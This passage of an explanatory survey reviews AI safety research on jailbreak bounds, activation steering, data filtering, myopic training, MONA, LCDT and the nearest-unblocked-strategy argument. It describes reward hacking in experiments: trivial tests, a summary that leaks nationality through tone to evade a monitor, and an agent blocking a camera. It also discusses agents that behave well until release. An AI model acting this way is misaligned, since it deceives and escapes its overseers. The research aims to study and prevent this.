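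This comparison involves one pair of models, and its interpretation depends on the formula. Across seven tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the Bayesian formula fitted about as well as three curves with no Bayesian meaning; all four had average errors between 16.0% and 16.8%. Arora and colleagues accordingly don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners. The suppressed behaviour did come back, but the idea that its prior was lowered while the ability stayed intact is an interpretation.

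### A theorem about suppressed behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general result of the same kind. They give every sentence a score for some behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

The weight α is the prior of the badly behaved part. The theorem makes three assumptions:

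- α is greater than zero.
- Whatever text comes before, the expected score of P_bad is at most γ, a negative number.
- When text comes from P_bad, each further sentence favours P_bad over P_good by more than β on average, measured as a natural logarithm, however long the text already is.

Then for any ε above zero there is a text of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the expected score of the whole model is below γ + ε. In other words, some text makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad part.

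The proof is similar to the odds calculation. Since the average sentence from P_bad favours P_bad by more than β, at least one text of n sentences favours it by a factor of more than e^(βn). This factor multiplies the odds of the bad part and, for large enough n, outweighs any positive α. If α is one in a million and e^β is 4, the first term is about ten sentences. The other two terms cover the move from even odds to near certainty, and for ε = 0.1 they add fewer than three sentences.

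Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If a developer draws k answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the bound grows by ln(k)/β, so choosing from a thousand answers adds only five sentences when e^β is 4. Under further assumptions, rules at the start of the prompt raise the bound in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's good replies enter the context as evidence for P_good, so the bound on the user's text grows with the amount the model has written.

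### How far real models meet the assumptions

Anyone can write a language model as a mixture, for example by grouping the sources of its training text into good and bad. But a real model may not have a mixture that satisfies the other two assumptions. One of them, that the bad part stays bad after every possible text, is implausible because even a malicious writer produces harmless sentences in many settings. But the proof uses this assumption only for the one text it constructs, so a weaker version would be enough.

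The argument depends heavily on the assumption about β. Nobody can extract P_bad from a trained model, so Wolf and colleagues estimated β by comparing the chat version of Llama 2 13B with a stand-in for P_bad, a copy they had fine-tuned to behave in the opposite way on a personality trait. They report possible values of 5 to 20 for β and 18 to 30 for ln(1/α). These put α between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, yet even the highest ln(1/α) and lowest β make the first term only six sentences. For one trait, a fitted curve implied that the model's behaviour would turn after about three sentences, and it did turn at about that length. This change in behaviour fits the theory, but a fine-tuned copy can differ from anything inside the original model.

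In the same measurements, β was about five times smaller for the model without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training lowers the prior of bad behaviour but also makes bad behaviour more distinct from good behaviour. Each sentence would then be stronger evidence, which would undo part of the benefit of the lower prior.

The assumption could fail in a model with different training. P_good covers the user's text as well as the model's replies. If training includes many conversations in which a user supplies bad examples and the assistant still behaves well, such examples are also likely under P_good. They are then weak evidence for P_bad, and β may be close to zero for anything a user can write. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of protection, which would work by lowering the likelihood ratio. The odds calculation suggests that this is far more effective than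 lowering the prior.

The theorem also applies only to a model with fixed weights and to the next sentence it produces. It doesn't cover a separate program that blocks bad outputs. If α is zero, the theorem has no implications.

### Belief as a sum of prior and evidence

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, first released in November 2025, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the odds calculation that also covers interventions inside the model. In *activation steering*, a developer adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations to push it towards some concept. The list is usually the difference between the model's average activations on texts that express the concept and on texts that don't. Bigelow and colleagues proposed that steering changes the prior while examples add evidence:

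log posterior odds = b + a·m + g·N^(1−d)

Here b is the prior log odds, m the strength of the steering, N the number of examples, and a and g are constants fitted to each model's behaviour. The exponent is below 1, so each example adds less than the one before.

They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas that the model rarely adopts by default, such as a moral nihilist, and up to 128 examples. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others, with a correlation of 0.98 between predictions and results. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. A sentiment task with rearranged labels gave similar results.

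Because each additional example adds less evidence, a low prior gives more protection than it did in the table. With the same prior odds of one in a million, a first example that multiplies the odds by four, and d = 0.5, reaching even odds takes about 100 examples instead of 10. Making the prior odds a thousand times smaller adds about 125 examples instead of five. Enough examples can still overcome the prior, but a limit on input length could keep them from fitting.

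The model's behaviour can still change abruptly once it has seen enough examples, so safety tests with short contexts may miss it. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting the crossover point could help developers avoid it. They fitted the formula to average behaviour on two-sided concepts, in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Behaviour stopped following the pattern when steering was very strong, and steering had no clear effect on some models.

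A later paper, *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason to doubt that examples have a fixed value as evidence. It gave nine models with 8 to 397 billion weights evidence about a biased coin, then added new tosses to measure how far the models' estimates moved. For an ideal observer, a list of 64 tosses and a statement of how many were heads are both worth 64 tosses of evidence. In these models the list was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the statement 9 to 151, and the largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, both forms were worth between 58 and 67 tosses.

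Li and colleagues also used steering to give models the estimate that a long list of tosses would have produced. In two models with 8 billion weights, sixteen new tosses erased this estimate, but an unrelated passage of the same length did not. A model can therefore give the desired answer immediately after steering and stop giving it after a little contrary evidence.

### Inference or copying

A model could learn from context without weighing hypotheses, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating what came next. Induction circuits are the parts of a network that do this. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate copying from inference in *Belief or Circuitry?*, using two hidden maps of sixteen words. One map arranges the words in a ring, where each has two neighbours, and the other arranges them in a 4 by 4 grid. Llama 3.1 8B read long random walks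 on these maps and had to continue with a neighbour of the current word.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues let the prior log odds of each map depend on how many bits it takes to list its links, 96 for the grid and 64 for the ring. The fitted prior was lower for the grid, which they interpret as a bias against complexity. But the formula has two adjustable numbers and only two priors to fit, so it can match any pair of values. The grid also differs from the ring in ways other than complexity, so its lower prior may have another cause.

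The evidence from the model's activations is stronger. When the text mixed walks on both maps in equal shares, the researchers could recover each map from a separate direction in the activations. Simple copying should have produced a single blended map. They also inserted activations from grid walks while the model was reading ring walks. Its predictions moved towards grid neighbours, including links absent from the ring text. Those links may have appeared in the grid text, though, so the inserted activations could have carried copied predictions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying probably work together.

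If so, the context may be able to produce a behaviour even when the prior gives no probability to the corresponding hypothesis, because a model that copies can continue a pattern it has never seen.

### Learners without the right hypothesis

The odds calculation takes the list of hypotheses as given. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the list is too short. The task has 16 positions in a row, each labelled 0 or 1, and 8% of the labels shown are flipped at random. Under the familiar rules, every position from some threshold upwards has label 1. Under the richer rules, only positions inside an interval have label 1, so those above its upper end go back to 0. An interval looks like a threshold until labels from above its upper end appear.

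The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of such labels, and one group never saw an interval. When these transformers were given one, they treated the unexpected zeros as a sign that the threshold had moved. Their predictions therefore also changed at positions well below the interval's upper end, where an interval rule would not have changed them, and showed no step at the edge. A learner that gives a hypothesis a prior of zero still responds to evidence for it, but has to fit that evidence to the hypotheses it has.

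In another experiment, the transformers first learned from data in which 25% of sequences followed interval rules, then trained for 20,000 more steps on data with no such sequences. The prior implied by their predictions fell from 0.25 to 10^−7.4, a factor of more than six million. Yet they recognised an interval only seven observations later than an ideal observer with the original prior would have. The delay was short because, as in the odds calculation, the evidence needed to offset a lower prior grows only with the logarithm of the drop.

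The lost behaviour was also easy to restore, as 200 to 600 training steps on the original data brought back the old prior. Evidence for the interval rule had remained readable in the network's activations. Training the behaviour away had made it very improbable but had not reduced its probability to zero.

Li and colleagues also tested 14 versions of language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They compared pairs of histories that any threshold rule explains equally well, where only one history in each pair supports an interval. After three unexpected positions, an ideal observer with a prior of at least 0.005 would make more than 80% of the full shift towards the interval. The language models made 9% to 43% of that shift, and their responses didn't match those of an ideal observer with any small prior. Like the learners that had never seen an interval, they showed no step at the interval's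 edge.

Intervals almost certainly appeared in these language models' training text, but the models behaved in this task as if they lacked the hypothesis. Failure to use a hypothesis is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks it. If a safety test finds no response to context, evaluators could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the relevant hypothesis.

The study also asks when a richer family of rules is worth opening, if doing so has a cost. The alternative is to memorise each exception. Opening the family is better when

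n × g × H > difference in price

where n is the number of positions that the new rule would predict correctly and no memorised exception covers, g is the expected loss at each step from getting one of them wrong, and H is the number of steps left. A single repeated anomaly can make the interval the most probable explanation long before it is worth paying for. Small transformers learned this trade-off from rewards alone.

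Without explicit reasoning, the language models' choices hardly depended on whether the history supported an interval. Three models that could reason at length correctly weighed the benefit against the price and the remaining steps when the prompt stated the benefit. When they had to estimate it from the history, only one finished its reasoning, and it still failed to estimate the benefit.

### Is zero support achievable?

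Strictly speaking, an ordinary language model gives every text some probability above zero, because its last step is a softmax, whose outputs are always positive. This matters less when the model lacks knowledge. Suppose a model has never seen a certain 20-digit number and gives each possible number a chance of one in 10²⁰. Only text that reveals the digits can make the right number more likely than the others. Examples of an assistant readily reciting other numbers may make the model more likely to answer, but they do not favour any candidate over another, so the likelihood ratio between candidates is 1.

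Context can outweigh a learned disposition to decline, because a model that already knows how to do something needs only evidence that this is an occasion for doing it. It therefore makes sense that developers have tried to remove nearly all of the relevant knowledge from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), after filtering out text related to biological threats. They measured the effect with questions about related knowledge that is harmless in itself. The stronger filter removed every document with two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the main training documents. A weaker filter sent some of these documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1%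 of the computation used in training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Methods applied after ordinary training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and in O'Brien and colleagues' own comparison, filtering outperformed them by more than a factor of ten. The small transformers, by contrast, recovered intervals in 200 to 600 steps. The tasks are very different, but the difference in results fits the same explanation, since the small transformers had once learned the rule and kept traces of it, while the filtered models had little to recover.

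But the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the context, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with supplied information.

This is what we would expect from the example of the 20-digit number. Filtering removes facts from the weights but leaves the general ability to read a text and apply it, which is most of what makes a language model useful. It can prevent harm if the missing facts are hard to find elsewhere, but it is much weaker if the model can look them up.

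Filtering is also never complete. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could produce basic French because the English documents it was trained on contained short French phrases. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In models with up to 1.8 billion weights, token filtering did less damage to ability in the neighbouring subject of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

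The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exams but did not get noticeably worse at other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model, which counters the concern that a model must understand a subject to decline questions about it.

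These factors grew with the size of the model, whereas the preference for nearby pixels in ConViT's upper layers weakened during training. The filtered models still improved at medical text as they grew, but much more slowly than unfiltered ones. A large enough model might therefore still learn a good deal from related subjects or from text the filter missed, and the models in the experiments were much smaller than current systems.

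Filter quality is a practical limit. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls obtaining good labels at scale a critical challenge. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if it removes more text than necessary, given enough training compute.

Filtering also seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A domain such as virology has its own vocabulary and documents. Deceiving someone or ignoring an instruction requires hardly any special knowledge, and a model can learn how people do these things from novels, news and history. Removing all of that text would also remove much of what the model needs to understand people, so developers probably cannot reduce support for such behaviours to zero.

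## Whether short-sighted training keeps an agent short-sighted

Many of the plans that worry safety researchers give something up now for a larger gain later. A system might behave well until its developers release it, or spend time disabling a sensor before doing what the sensor would have recorded. Training is *myopic* if it optimises only for immediate reward. It never strengthens an action for its later consequences, so it gives a system no direct reason to learn such plans. This is a structural constraint on the training objective, but it only makes far-sighted plans less likely, since a network's weights can still encode them.

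### Removing later rewards from the objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state. Ordinary training favours actions that maximise the expected value of the *discounted return*:

r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 7.29, so it is worth giving up 1 now to get it. With γ = 0, only the first term remains, and the rule becomes

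choose the a that maximises r(s, a)

Under this rule, the same trade is simply a loss of 1.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether setting γ to 0 is enough to make a learner behave myopically. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

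| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gives ½ more reward than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. A myopic learner should still defect, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test. Cooperation is harmless here and stands for any behaviour that is rewarded only later.

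Each learner had a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. A standard reinforcement learning method adjusted that number with γ = 0. Learners trained this way almost always ended up defecting, as intended.

### How selection brings foresight back

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that compares learners and changes them. They used population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and pauses at regular intervals. At each pause, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. They scored learners by their reward on the last step before the pause. In large populations with short intervals, the learners often ended up cooperating, although their own training still used γ = 0.

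This follows from the reward table. At the pause, a learner that has been defecting earns −½ and one that has been cooperating earns 0, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually persistent cooperator by chance, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

Cooperation also survived when the outer loop compared learners after every step, so its longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Selection can also act on the correlation between a learner's successive actions, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago as well. A learner that switches to defecting gets a reward of ½ once and then −½ on every later step, so it soon falls behind the cooperators.

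Krueger and colleagues looked for methods with only one of these two features. When an outer loop adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over an interval, cooperation returned only if the interval was longer than one step. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. This method estimates each action's value, here by averaging the immediate rewards the action has earned, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate.

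If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But suppose each move repeats the previous one with probability q. Defecting then averages ½ − q and cooperating q − 1, so cooperating looks better when q is above ¾. It looks better because the learner credits the current move with a reward that came from the previous one, not because the learner plans ahead.

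In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner ended up cooperating most of the time. The researchers had given it one made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and treated its previous move as cooperation. Without this artificial start, it always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that ordinary Q-learning often fails this way.

A second test, on forecasting, gave similar results for outer loops. The best forecast for each of two random numbers was zero, but a forecast above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step. Selection pushed the learners towards this larger forecast, which increased their error at the current step but reduced it at the next.

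### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner arrives after it, which helps a competitor because the outer loop ranks learners against each other.

With swapping, none of the Q-learning runs settled on cooperation. Under population-based training, cooperation fell in most settings to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

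Swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers used the service more if it showed them what they liked. The outer loop selected systems that predicted clicks accurately. A system could improve its accuracy by learning about its readers, or by changing which readers it had and what they liked. Selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the mix of readers change faster and readers' interests change faster and further. For a given level of accuracy, selection increased these changes only among systems that were right more than 60% of the time, so less accurate systems apparently couldn't improve by changing their readers.

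Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the copies of the news service became so different that behaviour suited to one no longer suited another. If they are right, the method is limited to environments that stay similar, which is hard to arrange when the environment includes people. Outer loops are also common outside research. A company that tries several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best figures after six months is selecting for effects over six months, whatever γ it used to train each version.

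### MONA adds an overseer's foresight

An agent that learns only from immediate reward will do badly at tasks that need preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, therefore proposed having an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its rule is

choose the a that maximises r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how much an action will help with the rest of the task, which the overseer must make without observing the action's results. An agent can therefore learn to take the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why that step is useful.

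MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards, but in MONA the reward for a later step did not affect the training of an earlier one.

In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then code that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, it wrote more varied tests and code that sorted the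 list. Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more training reward, but MONA's code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In the second, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

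Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more sceptically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed at about 0.4. The summary leaked nationality much as soft scores leak information in concept bottlenecks. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened the leak because the reward for the decision also trained the summary, which it does not do under MONA.

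The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 by 4 grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent is supposed to push in only one. But it can push one box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The third row is from Heath's own experiment, in which simple trained classifiers replaced the perfect overseer.

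| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

MONA might have worked only because the agent never discovered that it could block the camera. To check, Farquhar and colleagues started some runs with an agent that always blocked it. Training with MONA made this agent stop and push in a single box, so the method can remove the habit as well as prevent it.

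Heath's result is harder to interpret because the agent with learned approval neither completed the task nor cheated in about 88% of cases, and an agent that can barely push a box has little chance to cheat. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether MONA stays safe when an imperfect overseer trains a capable agent.

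### What MONA costs and where it fails

MONA gives up any strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

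How well MONA performs depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal agent would collect. If it equals the future reward that a particular expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as copying that expert. In Camera Dropbox, an agent with no approval had to plan several steps ahead to solve the task. When the approval was noisy, a somewhat longer horizon could make up for the noise without leading to cheating, but even longer horizons eventually brought the cheating back.

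Cheating also returned when the approval depended on what actually happened. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the researchers used the result as the summary's approval. The summarising agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it. The agent's training was still myopic, but the approval now contained information about later consequences. The outer loop brought in the same kind of information in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

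Checking results is usually the easiest way to make feedback more accurate, but a developer who improves an overseer by showing it how earlier plans turned out could gradually turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. An agent can also gain approval by misleading the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to judge reliably, but they expect this to be difficult with very capable systems.

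A shorter horizon is also not always safer. A myopic agent can take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happens to earn immediate reward, and then be only one step away from the rest of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less likely than a deliberate search for such plans, but because it could happen, they cannot prove that myopic optimisation rules the plans out.

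### Cutting the links to other agents

Designers can also try to make an agent's decision rule myopic. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects according to its model of what causes what. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes a variant called lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT. Before each choice, an LCDT agent finds every path in its causal model from its decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions, and cuts the last link in each path.

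Suppose an agent is considering whether to send someone a misleading message. Normally, the message would arrive and influence the person's decision. LCDT cuts the link between the message and the decision, so the agent still expects the message to arrive but treats the decision as unaffected, with a fixed probability for each thing the person might do. Misleading the person then appears to achieve nothing, so the agent has no reason to do it.

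The essay tests this on an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use. Misbehaving earns a reward of 1 in training, where an overseer catches it, and 4 in use. An ordinary agent may therefore behave well until its release. An LCDT agent doesn't expect good behaviour to influence the overseer, so it sees no benefit in waiting and misbehaves immediately. The essay counts this as a success because developers would see the problem during training.

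An agent that expects to influence nobody can do little that requires working with people. The essay concedes that such an agent could not even ask someone to open a door, and suggests using LCDT for systems that predict what a person would say, since prediction doesn't require influencing anyone.

Commenters on the essay argued that the damage goes further. An LCDT agent deciding whether to burn a kite that someone is flying can predict that the kite will be gone, but it has to keep its earlier probabilities for what the person will do, such as steering the kite left or right. It could end up 99% certain that the kite no longer exists and 80% certain that the person is still flying it. Nearly every action changes what somebody can do next, so contradictions like this would be common. An LCDT agent might even delete itself to free disk space, because it would assume that its future self would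 carry on as before.

A defender of LCDT replied that the agent uses the false model only to make decisions and can keep an accurate one for learning. This keeps the agent's knowledge accurate, but its choices still depend on the false predictions. The defence is more convincing for a pure simulator, though one commenter doubted that a system could simulate people without creating parts that count as agents, which it would then mispredict.

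LCDT also has loopholes. An agent that wants a person to press button A could swap the wiring of buttons A and B, so that whichever one the person chooses has the effect of the other. LCDT allows this because it cuts the link to the person's choice but not the link to the wiring. The agent would have no reason to hide the swap, which might make it easy to catch. A worse problem is that LCDT applies only to the parts of the model marked as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of unmarked mechanisms, LCDT cuts nothing and the agent can deceive that person freely.

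### A myopic agent that cooperates

An agent can care only about its immediate reward and still act as if it cared about later ones. *Open Problems with Myopia*, another LessWrong essay, illustrates this with two myopic players, Alice and Bob. The table shows Alice's reward first and Bob's second:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

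Alice never loses by defecting. If Bob cooperates, she gets 2 instead of 1, and if he defects, she gets −1 either way. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that their actions get swapped, so that Alice carries out Bob's choice and Bob carries out hers. If Alice chooses to defect and Bob to cooperate, she gets 2 without a swap and −1 with one, an average of 0.5. The same calculation for the other cases gives both players these expected rewards:

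| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1 | 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 0.5 | −1 |

Cooperating is now better for Alice whatever Bob does, although she still cares only about her own reward in this round. This can hold even when the chance of a swap is below one half. If the probability of a swap is p and Bob cooperates, Alice earns 2 − 3p on average by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so cooperating is better when p is above one third. If Bob defects, cooperating is better for any p above zero.

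Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing a button gives an agent 1 now but takes 10 from every agent at a step after the thousandth. An agent that knows it is at step 5 should press it. If the agent doesn't know its step and assigns probability q to being past the thousandth, its expected gain from pressing is 1 − 10q, which is negative once q exceeds 10%. The essay suggests that a system unsure whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively for a similar reason.

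A myopic agent might also reason that its predecessors think as it does. Suppose pressing the button adds 1 to the current reward and subtracts 10 from the next episode's reward. An agent that presses can infer that its predecessor probably pressed too, so its total is −9. If it refrains, it can expect 0. Some decision theories accept this argument, while others reject it because refraining now cannot change what a predecessor did. The Q-learner in Krueger and colleagues' test learned to refrain by averaging its rewards, without this reasoning.

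It is unclear how often trained systems would reason like this. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects standard reinforcement learning to teach reward-seeking agents to defect in such dilemmas if their training includes similar situations and rewards single actions. Citing work by Krueger and colleagues, the commenter adds that selection between whole agents could have the opposite effect.

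### What has to be myopic

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 makes only the learner's own updates myopic. Myopic training also requires that nobody selects among learners by their later results, and that approval doesn't depend on what an action led to. The environment must not let a learner collect rewards from its earlier actions and credit them to its current one. These are all facts about training, which developers can in principle check. For the agent itself to be short-sighted, the trained model must also make its decisions myopically, which is much harder to check.

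Myopic training does not prove that a model is myopic, because the training reward depends on what the model does, not why it does it. Suppose one model gives correct answers to get the immediate reward, and another gives them so that developers will release it. Their answers and rewards are the same, so training does not favour either model. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws on an analysis that found three families of motivation that would all do as well as possible in training.

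A model can also learn to plan from data that has nothing to do with reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still produce coherent paragraphs. The people who wrote the training text were planning ahead, and predicting their words well means reproducing some of that planning. Later myopic training won't necessarily remove the model's ability to plan.

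Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing an incentive for a behaviour and prohibiting it. Myopic training discourages a far-sighted plan only if at least one step lowers the immediate reward. MONA could train an agent to stop blocking the camera because, with perfect approval, blocking it scored worse than going straight for the hole. If every step of a far-sighted plan already earns the most immediate reward, as it would for a model that behaves well while waiting for its release, myopic training reinforces those steps and leaves the plan intact.

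Developers could look for such plans with tests like the prisoner's dilemma above, in which far-sighted behaviour reduces immediate reward. Cooperation would show that something other than immediate reward is influencing the model, but a model that defects may either be myopic or have recognised the test and behaved as its developers hoped.

Even a model that is certainly myopic can be unsafe. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent whose only goal at each moment is not to press the button. It gives up the immediate reward, as a far-sighted agent would, without considering the future. For any sequence of actions, however harmful, there is a myopic goal that would produce it.

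## Whether capable agents are under pressure to avoid their limits

Unlike the leaks in concept bottlenecks, instrumental pressure requires a system with goals. The argument is that a capable agent will tend to get around a limit because the limit keeps it from achieving something. It needs five premises:

1. The system has a goal and compares plans by how well they achieve it.
2. A limit rules out or penalises the best plan, so the system achieves less if it behaves as its designers intended.
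3. Some other plan, which the limit doesn't cover, would recover part of the loss.
4. The system is capable enough to find this plan and carry it out.
5. Nothing else the system cares about, including the risk and effort involved, outweighs the gain.

Greater capability makes it easier for a system to find and carry out a workaround, but it doesn't give the system goals or make it indifferent to risk or to the people who set the limit. Informal versions of the argument often leave out the premise about competing concerns, though much of the dispute among philosophers depends on it.

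### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a system can choose among three plans, which it values at 100, 98 and 70. Its designers want it to choose the plan it values at 70. They notice that it prefers the one it values at 100, so they ban that plan by attaching a penalty of 50.

| Plan | No penalty | Penalty on the banned plan | Penalty on the variant too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned plan | 100 | 50 | 50 |
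| Close variant | 98 | 98 | 48 |
| Intended plan | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Under the ban, the system loses 2 points and switches to a plan almost identical to the banned one. A penalty of 5,000 would have the same effect, because it doesn't apply to this variant. If the designers penalise the variant too, the system chooses the intended plan, but only until it finds another plan worth more than 70 that neither penalty covers.

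Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates this pattern with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it discovers heroin, and its programmers add a penalty of 100 for administering it. The AI considers cocaine, then a drug nobody has invented yet, then a machine that administers drugs on its behalf, then paying people to administer them, and then advertising. The programmers block each plan. The AI goes back to helping with the rubbish and seems to be behaving well, until it finds a way to alter people's brains directly. By then it is too capable for the programmers to change its goal against its will.

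A patch can block every plan the system can currently find and still fail later, when the system finds new ones. Tests run just after the patch would not reveal this weakness.

According to Arbital, the pattern is expected only under three conditions. The system must be searching for whatever meets some criterion. The possible plans must be too varied for anyone to list, unlike the moves in noughts and crosses, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is equivalent. The designers must also be unable to state exactly what they want. In chess they can, because the rules define a win.

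The search can also be the training process itself, as in the concept bottlenecks that still leaked after whitening.

The more variants there are, the more likely the designers are to miss one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 variants are worth more than 70 and the designers have an independent 99% chance of covering each. They would cover all 500 only 0.7% of the time, and the system needs just one that they missed. A good general rule would do much better because it would cover many variants at once. Arbital recommends listing the kinds of plan a system may use instead of the kinds it may not, so that unforeseen plans are forbidden by default. This also forbids useful unforeseen plans, which was the main drawback of MONA.

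A critic who commented on the Arbital entry agrees with the reasoning but doubts that developers will make this mistake. The critic thinks a design that maximises something while penalising a list of exceptions looks too unpromising for reasonable people to build, and expects them to look for systems that don't maximise an explicitly defined quantity, such as systems that choose actions people would approve of. The reply was that approval-seeking systems will probably also search for a maximum once someone works out the details. The MONA experiments give each side some support, since approval prevented multi-step cheating until the approval came to depend on actual results.

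### Aversions that general reasoning can bypass

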